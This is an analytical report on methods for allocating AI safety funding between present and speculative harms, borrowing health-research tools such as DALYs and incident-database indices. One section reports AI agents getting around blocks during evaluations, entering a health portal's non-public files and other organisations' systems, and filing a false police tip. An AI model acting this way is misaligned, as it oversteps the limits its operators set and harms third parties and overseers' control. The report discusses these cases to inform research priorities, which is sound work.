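# Methods for allocating safety research effort between present and speculative AI harms

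## The choice between present and speculative harms, and the methods health funders use

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. The governments, foundations and AI companies that fund it have more proposals than money or trained researchers. Some of the harms happen every day, such as scams with cloned voices, discrimination by hiring software, and arrests of the wrong person after a face-recognition match. Others, such as AI systems escaping human control, have never happened at the scale people fear. Funders of health research have faced a comparable choice for decades and have developed formal methods for making it. A few researchers have begun to try those methods on AI.

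Suppose a foundation has $10 million and two proposals that each need the full amount. One team wants to build tools that detect AI-enabled fraud. The other wants to find ways to keep AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks on their own) from escaping their operators' control. The fraud team can show the foundation police reports and bank losses, while the control team can show arguments, laboratory tests and, since the summer of 2026, a number of odd incidents.

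Fraud is a *present harm*, meaning harm from AI systems that has already occurred and could in principle be counted. Loss of control is a *speculative harm*, meaning harm that has not yet occurred at the scale feared, so researchers have to estimate its size and probability without a record. The term "speculative" does not indicate how likely the harm is. Each proposal belongs to a *research agenda*, a line of research that somebody could fund.

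### Three positions

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the linguist Emily Bender want present harms to come first. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. These harms already have victims, and outsiders can check the research on them. Hanna and Bender contrast that research with company reports on the capabilities of new models, which nobody can test because the companies withhold the data. Bender also co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that AI harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated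 systems", so regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

People who hold this position often also claim that talk of catastrophe draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes that argument premise by premise and questions its causal links. It argues, for instance, that extra investment in AI could pay for work on both sorts of harm, and that many people who warn of extinction also campaign about present problems. These are fair replies to a claim about public debate, but they don't help the foundation much, because any part of its single $10 million grant that goes to the control team is unavailable to the fraud team.

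The case for working on speculative harms rests first on scale, irreversibility and neglect. It owes much to longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) traces the reasoning through two philosophers. Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that longtermists should care about existential risks because these could prevent future generations from being born, and in 2020 Toby Ord ranked AI as the greatest such risk this century. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A court can release and compensate someone whom the police arrested by mistake, but nobody could remedy an extinction. Research on these harms is neglected because people who do not exist yet can't sue, vote or complain, so they can't create the usual pressure for it.

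All of this depends on the catastrophe being likely enough to matter. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also makes this point: if the leading arguments for AI catastrophe are weak, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively better uses of the money. (Some philosophers would reply that even a tiny probability of a vast harm should take priority, a claim that belongs with the decision models for deep uncertainty.) Experts disagree about the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same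 sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. The survey's author takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, but it is equally possible that people who aren't worried don't bother to learn the vocabulary.

A third view is that the foundation is posing the question badly, because much research helps with both present and speculative harms. Critch and Krueger (2020), who put existential safety first, hold in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that most work relevant to existential safety also bears on smaller-scale problems of safety and ethics. In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) draws a comparison with a coal plant. Neighbours protest about the soot, people far away protest about the climate, and he thinks the two groups should be allies against those who don't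 care about either. (Carlini works at Anthropic, which sells language models, and tells readers to bear that in mind.) The comparison works well for politics, since closing the plant satisfies both groups, but it is less useful for setting a research budget. A filter on the chimney catches soot but not carbon dioxide, so a funder who can afford either filters or carbon capture, but not both, still has to choose.

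*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and concluded that the split between near-term and long-term problems "may oversimplify" the field. Some ideas appear in work on every time span, such as adversarial robustness, which concerns systems that keep working when someone tries to fool them. But the largest group of papers dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an AI agent will let people correct it. Part of this imbalance comes from the search, which looked for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align" and ended in November 2023. Still, a foundation worried about loss of control would find little reassurance in a literature focused more on problems such as mislabelled images.

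Safety and ethics researchers mix less than their topics do. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted 6,442 conference papers into "safety" and "ethics" by keyword and found that 83.1% of co-authorships were between two people in the same camp. Only 9.5% of the papers used keywords from both. The 83.1% may overstate the divide, because it follows exactly from the rates for each camp (73.5% for safety, 68.2% for ethics) if the calculation has no category for people who do both. Under Roytburg and Miller's classification, such people make up 51% of researchers with two or more papers.

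Many researchers define "AI safety" as chiefly concerning catastrophic or long-term risks, as *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) documents. This usage is as old as the phrase itself. A foundation that announces a "safety" programme may therefore have partly decided to favour the control team over the fraud team before either applies.

### The boundary moves

Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Bender told the BBC AI companies' warnings about their own products were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Within months, those companies were disclosing things their own agents had done.

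In one case in June, OpenAI was running an internal evaluation in which its models had to look up answers to questions about Australia. The country's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an agent was repeatedly blocked from the information it was looking for and found a way around the blocks (ABC News, *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026). It got into non-public files connected with the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" and had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names but, as far as its review could find, no patient records.

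In the other case, on July 18, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the form to say it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip went into the spam folder and no detective saw it. Anthropic uses the term "persistence" for the general pattern in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

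There were other such incidents. In July, OpenAI had announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, during an evaluation (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records that Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations between April and July, after the test environments were misconfigured.

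An agent that gets past a barrier because it stands between the agent and its task used to be a hypothetical example in arguments about the future, but there are now documented incidents. It is now hard to call the behaviour imaginary, or to defend Hanna and Bender's description of language models as enormous Magic 8 Balls. The incidents are weaker evidence for catastrophe. Nothing in them looks like self-preservation or a bid for power, and a simpler explanation is that developers train these models to finish tasks and the models overdo it. The behaviour is therefore a small present harm, while the disaster that people fear from it remains speculative.

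The harm from the Medicare intrusion was small. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists it alongside a $439,000 report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department. That report cited works that do not exist, and it clearly cost more money than the intrusion did. A funder who counted only damage would score the intrusion near zero. Anyone who thinks it matters more than that is using it to forecast what later, more capable systems will do.

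The record also depends on what the companies disclose. Philadelphia's police didn't know about the false tip until Anthropic told them nearly twelve weeks later. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion in August and notified Australian officials on September 10. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many similar cases have gone unreported, so even the count of harms that have already happened is a minimum.

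### Why health research is the comparison

A health ministry or medical charity has one budget and hundreds of diseases to consider, and it can't know which laboratories will produce a vaccine. Its best advisers on malaria are malaria researchers, who stand to gain if malaria gets the money. AI funders have the same problem with advice. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, all of whom already believed to some extent that AI was an existential risk. They favoured work on interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model), evaluations and governance, but they disagreed about the main threat. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI system takes over, and two rejected it outright. A foundation that decides to put speculative harms first therefore still has to make most of its funding choices.

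Health funders turned to formal methods partly because of outrage over how research money was distributed. In 1990 the Commission on Health Research for Development drew attention to how little research addressed the needs of poor countries. A report published in 2000 called this the "10/90 gap", meaning that roughly 10% of the world's spending on health research went to the conditions responsible for 90% of its ill health. The figures were approximate and the gap may have narrowed since, but the slogan was effective. *How Are Health Research Priorities Set in Low and Middle Income Countries?* (McGregor, Henderson and Kaldor, 2014) credits the report with further encouraging formal priority setting, and identifies 91 such exercises, with more in 2013 than in any earlier year.

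Four families of method matter here.

- *Burden metrics* add up the total harm that a problem causes in a population over a period and express it in one unit, which in health is usually the disability-adjusted life year or DALY, one year of healthy life lost to early death or to illness. A funder can then set malaria beside depression and see whether research money follows the damage.
- *Expert scoring* asks many specialists to rate research ideas against fixed criteria, and the organisers rank the ideas by their scores. The best-known version is the CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, which accounts for 18% of the exercises that McGregor and colleagues found.
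- A *Delphi panel* is a group of experts who give anonymous judgements over several rounds and see the group's answers in between, so that they can change their minds without losing face. Researchers have already tried the approach on AI, with 272 experts.
- A *deliberative panel* brings together patients, citizens or other stakeholders, who receive evidence, discuss it and agree on priorities. It gives a say to people who live with the harm, where the other methods rely mostly on statisticians and specialists.

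Health funders have not settled on one method. WHO's *Methods with a focus on health R&D* page collects manuals for several rival procedures, and the most common approach in the 91 exercises was a workshop or conference that followed no established method (24%). All of the exercises consulted researchers, while 29% formally took account of patients or the community. Of the published reports, 78% gave no sign of a plan to carry out or follow up the priorities. McGregor and colleagues conclude that the published record is not enough to assess what these exercises achieved.

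### What the foundation would have to estimate

Besides the size of the burden, the foundation needs to know the *marginal value* of its grant, which is the harm that the next $10 million would avert. If banks already spend heavily on detecting fraud, another $10 million may change very little, even if fraud losses are large. The same sum might transform a field with fifty researchers, unless they have run out of good ideas. The foundation therefore also has to judge *tractability*, which is how much progress a given amount of extra money or effort would bring.

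Both sides of the AI debate face complaints about tractability. Roytburg and Miller describe an engineer's objection to AI ethics, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into changes to a model or its training. Researchers who study loss of control cannot test a remedy against a catastrophe that has not occurred, so they test it on today's systems and hope that the result carries over.

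The *horizon* is the period within which research must pay off, or harm must occur, to count. A short horizon favours present harms almost by definition. Health research priorities show a similar pattern. McGregor and colleagues could classify the top ten priorities of 24 priority-setting exercises by type of research. The median share was 35% for research on delivering care and zero for research on discovering new treatments. The participants may have been right, since poor countries often lack the means to deliver treatments that already work. But a foundation that borrows such a procedure should know that it has tended to favour delivery over discovery.

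Put together, these considerations give a general form for the value of a research proposal:

*V* = *p* × *s* × *H* × *u*

Here *p* is the probability that the research succeeds, *s* the share of the harm that a successful result would avert where people adopt it, *H* the size of the harm over the chosen horizon, and *u* the uptake, or how widely people adopt the result. To measure marginal value, *s* must exclude harm that other people's work would avert anyway. The foundation then compares *V* for equal budgets, here $10 million each.

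For a speculative harm, *H* is the probability *q* that the harm occurs multiplied by the loss if it does. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate what this implies.

| | Fraud detection | Control of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success, *p* | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Share of harm averted, *s* | 5% | 1% |
| Size of harm, *H* | $20 billion | *q* × $100 trillion |
| Uptake, *u* | 0.4 | 0.5 |
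| Value, *V* | $200 million | *q* × $50 billion |

The two proposals are worth the same when *q* is 0.4%. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 4% values the control project at $2 billion, ten times as much as the fraud project. Someone who puts it at 0.04% values the control project at $20 million, a tenth as much as the fraud project. These two people could agree on every other number in the table and still each be certain that the other is wasting the money. The other numbers are uncertain too, and their errors compound because the estimates are multiplied together. If four estimates are each three times too high, the result is 81 times too high.

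The foundation could narrow the range for fraud by collecting better data. Loss of control, however, involves *deep uncertainty*, meaning that the parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or the value of outcomes. All three are in dispute here. People disagree about *q*. They also disagree about *s*, because they differ on whether methods that restrain today's agents would restrain much more capable ones. And $100 trillion is a defensible value for the loss of the world economy, but a longtermist would consider it absurdly low for the loss of all future generations.

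Research that addresses both harms fits the same formula, with the two harms added together: *V* = *p* × *u* × (*s*₁*H*₁ + *s*₂*H*₂), where *s*₁*H*₁ is the term for fraud and *s*₂*H*₂ the term for loss of control. Whatever the value of *q*, *V* is at least *p* × *u* × *s*₁*H*₁, the part that comes from fraud. A funder with no idea what to believe about *q* therefore has reason to favor such research, provided the shared project does nearly as much about fraud as the specialists would have done with the same $10 million.

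## Measuring burden in health and in AI

The foundation's formula requires a value for *H*, the size of the harm. Health researchers usually measure this in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). The calculation is simple enough to try on AI, but DALYs incorporate contested value judgements and require data that nobody yet collects on AI.

### Building the DALY

The DALY dates from the first Global Burden of Disease study, which the World Bank commissioned in 1992. Mathers (2020), in *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization*, describes how Chris Murray at Harvard and Alan Lopez at WHO worked with more than 100 scientists to estimate the effects of more than 100 diseases and injuries in eight world regions. Most health officials were familiar only with death statistics, which barely reflect an illness that harms someone for thirty years without killing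 them. Many were surprised that mental disorders ranked among the leading causes of burden.

The unit has two parts. Years of life lost (YLL) cover early death. Years lived with disability (YLD) cover illness and injury, and "disability" here means any loss of health, short or long. *Global Burden of Leptospirosis* sets out the formulas in their simplest form:

YLL = number of deaths × years of life remaining at the age of death

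YLD = number of new cases × disability weight × average duration in years

DALYs = YLL + YLD

The years remaining come from a standard life expectancy. *Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases* describes the total as the gap between a population's actual health and an ideal in which everyone lives into old age in full health. Because the study uses one standard everywhere, a death at 30 counts as the same number of years lost in Malawi as in Japan.

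The disability weight is a number from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death) that someone must choose for each condition. In the 1990s a small group of health professionals chose the weights. For the 2010 edition of the study, Salomon, Vos and colleagues asked the public instead, as reported in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012). They surveyed 13,902 people in households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 online. Each respondent read short, non-technical descriptions of two imaginary people and said which one was healthier.

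These answers yield a scale because people disagree more when two conditions are similar in severity. If nearly everyone picks the same person as healthier, the conditions are far apart, and if respondents split evenly, the conditions are about equally bad. A statistical model turns the percentages into positions for 220 health states. The model gives the distances between conditions but not where 0 and 1 lie, so some online respondents also compared the benefits of programmes that save lives with those of programmes that prevent illness. Acute schizophrenia scored worst, at 0.76, while severe multiple sclerosis scored 0.71 and mild anaemia scored below 0.01.

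### A worked example for AI

Suppose that in one year AI systems cause ten deaths in a country, and that the victims had 45 years of life remaining on average. In the same year 2,000 people fall for scams with cloned voices, and each of them then has an anxiety disorder for six months. *Estimating distributions of health state severity for the global burden of disease* gives weights of 0.03 for mild anxiety, 0.13 for moderate and 0.52 for severe. If all 2,000 cases are moderate, the burden is:

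YLL = 10 × 45 = 450

YLD = 2,000 × 0.13 × 0.5 = 130

DALYs = 450 + 130 = 580

The deaths make up more than three-quarters of the total, but that share depends on how severe the fraud victims' anxiety is. The victims contribute only 30 DALYs if their anxiety is mild, but 520 if it is severe, which is more than the deaths contribute. To do this calculation with real numbers, a researcher would have to find the victims and ask how they had been since the fraud.

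The DALY total doesn't include the money the victims lost. If each of them lost $5,000, the combined loss of $10 million adds to the total only through the anxiety it caused. Privacy loss and discrimination also count only if they damage someone's health. An arrest after a false face-recognition match, for example, adds to the burden only if it injures the person or makes them ill.

Salomon and colleagues say that the study aims to measure only health loss, not welfare loss, which covers everything that makes a life go worse. They argue that many legal systems and treaties give health a special status. They also think it reasonable to expect people in different societies to agree more about health than about welfare, since how much an illness harms someone's life as a whole depends on things like whether they have insurance. Leaving out welfare matters little when a ministry is comparing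 malaria with depression. For AI, it excludes much of what Hanna and Bender want funders to put first, including housing discrimination and wage theft.

A funder could widen the unit by using the same survey method to ask the public to compare a leaked medical record or a racist hiring decision with months of ill health. But the unit would then measure welfare rather than health, and the hoped-for agreement between societies might disappear.

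### Objections to the unit

Critics have questioned disability weights since the 1990s, and much of the criticism is about whose opinion should count. Health professionals know many conditions, but mostly not from having had them. Patients know their own condition best but can't easily compare it with others. People with chronic illnesses also often adapt to them, so they may report a smaller loss than someone without the illness would expect. Salomon and colleagues chose to use the general public's judgments, partly on the democratic ground that the weights inform public policy.

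They also tested the objection that no single set of weights can suit every culture. The results from each survey correlated at 0.9 or higher with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the figure was 0.75. Correlations this high show strong agreement about the order of conditions and roughly how far apart they are, but they don't guarantee agreement about the weights themselves. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports a survey of 37,318 people that followed the same method. Its weights also correlated highly with the global ones, yet the weights for 55 of the 226 comparable conditions differed by more than a factor of two. Doubling the weight for anxiety doubles its estimated burden, even if the two sets of weights correlate well.

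The best reply to critics of the weights is that a funder can't avoid having some. A charity that spends $3 million on blindness and $1 million on depression has compared the two, and nobody can check how. Published weights at least let people see the comparison and argue with it.

The original study also used *age weighting*, in which the value of a year of life rose until a person's twenties and then steadily fell. Defenders usually argued that children and old people depend on young adults, but many people found age weighting offensive. *Burden of disease in Thailand* kept most of the study's method but rejected age weights, on the ground that children and older people should not count for less.

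*Discounting* was the other controversial choice. The original study valued a healthy year 3% less for each year it lay in the future. At that rate, a healthy year lost 50 years from now counts for about 23% (1/1.03⁵⁰) as much as one lost today, and one lost 100 years from now counts for about 5%.

Discounting reduces the measured burden of early deaths as well, because most of the years a young victim loses lie far in the future. *Economic Costs Associated with Motorbike Accidents in Kathmandu, Nepal* reproduces the original formula, which without age weights converts *L* lost years at a discount rate *r* to (1 − e^(−*rL*))/*r*. In the AI example, a 3% discount rate reduces 45 lost years to 24.7, so the ten deaths fall from 450 DALYs to 247. The burden from six months of anxiety barely changes, so the total drops from 580 to about 376 and the fraud victims' share of it rises from 22% to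 34%.

Age weighting and discounting can change the estimated burden even when the patients are the same. *Estimating the economic and social consequences for patients* reports the burden for one group of people with sleeping sickness in Zambia as 285 DALYs without either adjustment, 336 with age weighting, and 222 with both.

The standard argument for discounting is about consistency. Suppose a funder discounts money but not health, and can earn 3% on its savings. By waiting a year it could buy 3% more health, and next year the same reasoning would tell it to wait again, so it would never spend anything. Opponents answer that this is a puzzle about when to spend, and that it gives no reason to think a death in 2076 matters less than a death now. (Uncertainty about whether the future harm will happen is a separate matter. In the foundation's formula it belongs in *q*, the probability of the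 harm, and a funder who also raises the discount rate to allow for it counts it twice.)

For speculative harms, the decision whether to discount can determine which proposal is worth more. With the invented numbers for the foundation's two proposals, fraud detection and control of AI agents were worth the same without discounting when the probability of catastrophe was 0.4%. If the foundation discounts at 3%, the probability has to be about 1.75% for the two to tie if the catastrophe would come in 50 years, but only 0.54% if it would come in ten. Discounting therefore weakens the case for work on agent control much more if the catastrophe is distant than if it is near.

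The Global Burden of Disease study later dropped both age weighting and discounting. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which now runs the study, says this followed criticism and consultation with philosophers, ethicists and economists. The study also replaced the professionals' disability weights with those from public surveys, and has kept adding to them. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, which uses the 2021 edition, lists surveys in nine countries. Because the current unit has no discounting, a funder who uses it treats a healthy year lost in 2076 as equal to one lost today, though many health economists still discount when they compare the costs and benefits of treatments.

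Even when the values are settled, estimates of deaths can differ widely. IHME estimated that malaria killed 1.24 million people in 2010, while WHO's figure was 655,000. Mathers, who was in charge of WHO's statistics at the time and so is not a neutral witness, reports that a WHO expert meeting traced IHME's high figure for adults to the way it interpreted "verbal autopsies", which are interviews with relatives about how someone died. For deaths among children aged 5 to 14, IHME had the lower figure, 817,000 against the UN's 1.44 million, and later surveys were much closer to the UN's. Mathers also recalls WHO departments reading the data in ways that produced high numbers when they wanted funding and low ones when they wanted to show success. These disputes were about deaths, the easiest part of the burden to define, and involved well-funded teams with twenty years of experience.

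### What the AI incident databases contain

AI's closest equivalent to a burden table is the AI Incident Tracker, a project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Its incidents come from the AI Incident Database, where members of the public and experts submit reports, mostly drawn from the news, for editors to review. The tracker sorts each incident by type and rates how severe the harm was. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the version of 10 June 2026, which held 1,498 incidents.

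| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

Each incident gets severity ratings from 0 to 5, where 1 means negligible harm, on ten dimensions. The dimensions cover physical injury, financial loss, damage to property, infrastructure and the environment, malicious content, differential treatment of groups, and harm to privacy, democracy and civil rights. Each dimension has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm the rater infers from the description, so one incident has 30 ratings and the whole set has 44,940. The dimensions include much that DALYs leave out, such as privacy and discrimination,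 but not psychological harm. The harm to the anxious fraud victims in the worked example would therefore be recorded mainly as financial loss.

A language model does all the rating in the system that Simon Mylius built as a proof of concept and describes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025). The system's severity scale draws on an earlier one from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET had two people classify every incident independently, and colleagues then reviewed their work, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page. This process is slow, and the number of reports keeps growing.

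The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test of how well language models rate incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read the reports on ten incidents and rated them, then discussed their differences and agreed on final answers. The team compared those answers with the ratings of eight language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using. On severity, several models agreed with the final answers at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other.

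The two reviewers had not agreed much with each other. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That figure may exaggerate the disagreement, because the statistic tends to be low when most of the correct answers are the same, and most of the tracker's ratings are 1. Still, a funder's main reason to trust the model's ratings is that it does about as well as two people who often disagreed. The team also warns that language models sometimes invent details and tend to bunch their ratings in a narrow part of the scale, and it plans a larger test.

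Better ratings would not fix the bias in which incidents get reported. Reporting is voluntary, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says on its page *How is AI harming us?* that the data inevitably suffer from some sampling bias and that readers should treat trends as only indicative. Most incidents of harm from AI go unreported, according to a presentation that uses the same data and appears on the website of NIST, the US standards institute.

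The reports that do arrive are not a random sample. In its roundup for February to April, the AI Incident Database (2026) says that deepfake scams are prominent in news coverage and so in its own intake. It adds that reports in languages other than English matter because scammers often exploit people or things that are trusted locally. An editor who reads mainly English-language news will miss many of those cases. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. That may be partly because they do a lot of harm, but a fake video of a celebrity also makes an easy news story. Other harms may go unreported because the victim never learns that software was involved, as when a screening program rejects a tenant.

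Booth (2026) writes in TIME that reports of AI-related incidents rose 50% year on year. Some of that rise is surely real, but people also used AI much more and journalists wrote about it more, and the count doesn't separate these causes.

Even a complete count of incidents would not measure burden, because the database has one entry per event, whatever its size. A fraud ring with 2,000 victims may count as one incident, the same as a chatbot insulting one customer. The database also includes near misses, which harmed nobody. A burden estimate should exclude harm that would have happened without AI. Some of the people who lost money to a cloned voice, for example, would otherwise have lost it to an ordinary phone scam.

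Slow, widespread harms may never enter the database because there is no single incident to report. Generating electricity for data centres, for example, causes some air pollution, which harms some people's lungs. Health statisticians measure such harms by estimating how many people a risk factor affects and how much it raises their chance of illness. Researchers could use the same method to estimate harms from AI.

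Researchers estimate the burden of depression by interviewing a random sample of the population about their symptoms, not by counting newspaper stories. A foundation that wanted to estimate the burden of AI-enabled fraud could pay for a similar survey, asking people whether and how they had been scammed, how much they lost, and how they felt six months later. The survey would cost a small fraction of $10 million and would improve the foundation's estimate of *H* more than another thousand press reports would.

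### Can an index rank the harms?

Some statisticians have tried to set priorities from incident data without knowing how many people each incident hurt or how badly. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) propose an index called AIH that needs only an *ordinal* scale, which ranks levels without specifying the distances between them. This is attractive because annotators may agree that bodily injury is worse than financial loss even when they can't agree on how much worse.

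To calculate the index for a category of harm, you rank the severity levels from 1 (least severe) to *M* (most severe) and find the share of cases at each level. You then plot each level divided by *M* against the cumulative share of cases up to that level. The AIH score is the area under this curve, which is large when most cases are near the top of the scale.

That area has a simple formula. It works out as:

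AIH = (average level − ½) / *M*

The index is the average severity level, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Averaging the levels treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, so the index does make an assumption about the distances between levels, although Vei and colleagues present it as avoiding such assumptions.

Their main application used 816 annotations from the AIAAIC repository, another collection of AI incidents and controversies. The repository recorded who suffered each harm but not how bad it was, so they based severity on a ranking of the victims. Artists and content creators ranked lowest at 1, followed by workers at 5, users at 6, vulnerable groups at 7, government at 8 and the general public at 9. On this scale, the death of an artist counts as less severe than an inconvenience to the general public. Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, physical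 harm scored 0.73, and financial and business harm scored lowest at 0.51. Converted back with the formula, 0.85 means an average level of about 8, the level assigned to government. Political and economic harm scored highest largely because its victims are the government and the public, the two groups the researchers had ranked highest.

Vei and colleagues call their ordering illustrative and invite users to supply their own. When they tested it by randomly swapping neighbouring groups up to five times, the ranking of harms hardly changed. But so few swaps leave the general public at or near the top of the ordering. When they allowed any ordering, the scores for physical harm and for political and economic harm could each fall anywhere between 0.13 and 0.86. Someone who thinks harm to vulnerable people is the most serious kind could rank a different harm first using the same data.

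The MIT tracker suits the index better because it rates the harm, not the victim. Giudici and colleagues applied AIH to it. They also extended the Gini index, the standard measure of income inequality, to several dimensions so that it could handle each harm's direct, indirect and inferred ratings together. For each type of harm, they made a table of incident counts, with five rows for severity levels 1 to 5 and three columns for the kinds of rating. They then measured how unequal the rows were.

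The results appear below, with the average direct rating that each AIH score implies. (With ratings from 0 to 5 there are six levels, so *M* is 6.)

| Type of harm | AIH, direct harm | Implied average rating | Multidimensional Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1.65 | 0.359 |
| Civil rights | 0.316 | 1.40 | 0.370 |
| Privacy | 0.311 | 1.37 | 0.378 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 1.34 | 0.391 |
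| Differential treatment | 0.305 | 1.33 | 0.387 |
| Democracy | 0.274 | 1.14 | 0.420 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 1.14 | 0.438 |
| Property | 0.260 | 1.06 | 0.450 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 1.01 | 0.459 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.461 |

The Gini column ranks the harms in almost exactly the reverse order of the AIH column. Environmental harm, for example, ranks last on average severity and first on the Gini index. The only exceptions are financial harm and differential treatment, which are next to each other in the ranking.

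An older page of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, explains why. At that time, only one incident had a direct environmental rating above 1 (negligible harm). Almost every incident was therefore in the same row of the table, and a distribution with everything in one row is as unequal as possible. If every incident had a rating of 1 in all three columns, the formula would give 0.462, which is almost the same as environmental harm's score of 0.461.

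The formula would also give 0.462 if every incident had a rating of 5. The index depends on how tightly the incidents cluster, and shuffling the severity levels would not change it, so a type of harm that is always trivial gets the same score as one that is always disastrous.

Giudici and colleagues warn that high values don't by themselves mean greater severity, prevalence or importance, but they suggest that the top categories may deserve closer attention when people set priorities for mitigation. With these data, that advice would mislead the funder, who would start with the harms rated negligible in the tracker.

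AIH is better, because a higher score at least means higher ratings, but it still can't substitute for a measure of burden. The tracker's earliest entries include a 2018 incident that harmed aeroplane passengers and crew, rated 4 for direct physical harm, and one from the same year that harmed warehouse workers, rated 2. They enter an average only two points apart. In DALYs, an accident that kills 100 people with 45 years remaining each has a burden of 4,500, while an injury with a disability weight of 0.1 that lasts a month has a burden of less than 0.01 per person. Physical harm probably ranks so low in the table because most AI incidents hurt nobody physically, and the few that kill people add little to the average on a scale that stops at 5.

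### Scorecards instead of a single unit

Other researchers think the search for one number is a mistake. In *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, Jenkins and Nericcio (2023) propose a Human Impact Scorecard, which reports different kinds of benefit and harm on separate lines. The scorecard is based on the capabilities approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, who judge how well people live by what they are able to do and be.

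The scorecard starts from twelve capabilities: a full life, bodily health, bodily integrity, imagination and thought, sensation, emotion, practical reason, affiliation with others, relations with other species, play, control over one's material conditions, and a healthy natural environment. The assessor first identifies the field in which an AI system will operate and that field's aims, such as health in medicine. The assessor then picks the capabilities that match those aims and finds an established measure for each one, such as life expectancy, the rate of homelessness or a survey of how safe people feel.

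In one of their invented cases, an official at the US Department of Homeland Security has to choose between two face-recognition systems for a secure building. Product A saves 2.1 QALYs and Product B saves 1.7. (A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, works much like a DALY but measures health gained instead of health lost.) Product A also increases people's feeling of safety by 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 for Product B. But it needs more biometric data, and people rate their discomfort about privacy at 7 out of 10, compared with 3 for Product B. An official who compared only QALYs would choose Product A without considering privacy.

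Jenkins and Nericcio doubt that everything valuable in life reduces to a single unit. They object that QALYs ignore who gets the benefit, so a programme that helps people who are already healthy can beat one that helps the worst off. They also worry about *measurability bias*, the temptation to measure what is easy to measure. They cite research in which very poor people, asked about their main concerns, tended to talk more about powerlessness, shame and humiliation than about pain or material discomfort. Much of the harm in the AI ethics literature is similar. For example, a person wrongly accused of benefit fraud by an algorithm loses money but may mind the humiliation more.

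The scorecard can include these things, though some don't fit easily. Its inventors are unsure whether privacy and demeaning stereotypes belong under the existing twelve headings or need new ones. Some lines will contain only a judgement in words because no good measure exists.

The bigger difficulty is the final choice. Unless one option is better on every line, someone has to decide how much privacy is worth how much safety. In the face-recognition case, an official who picks Product B gives up 0.4 QALYs and some feeling of security in exchange for four points less discomfort. Jenkins and Nericcio say that some intuitive weighing is unavoidable. They suggest feeding the scores into a formal method for decisions with several criteria, but they leave that step out of their project.

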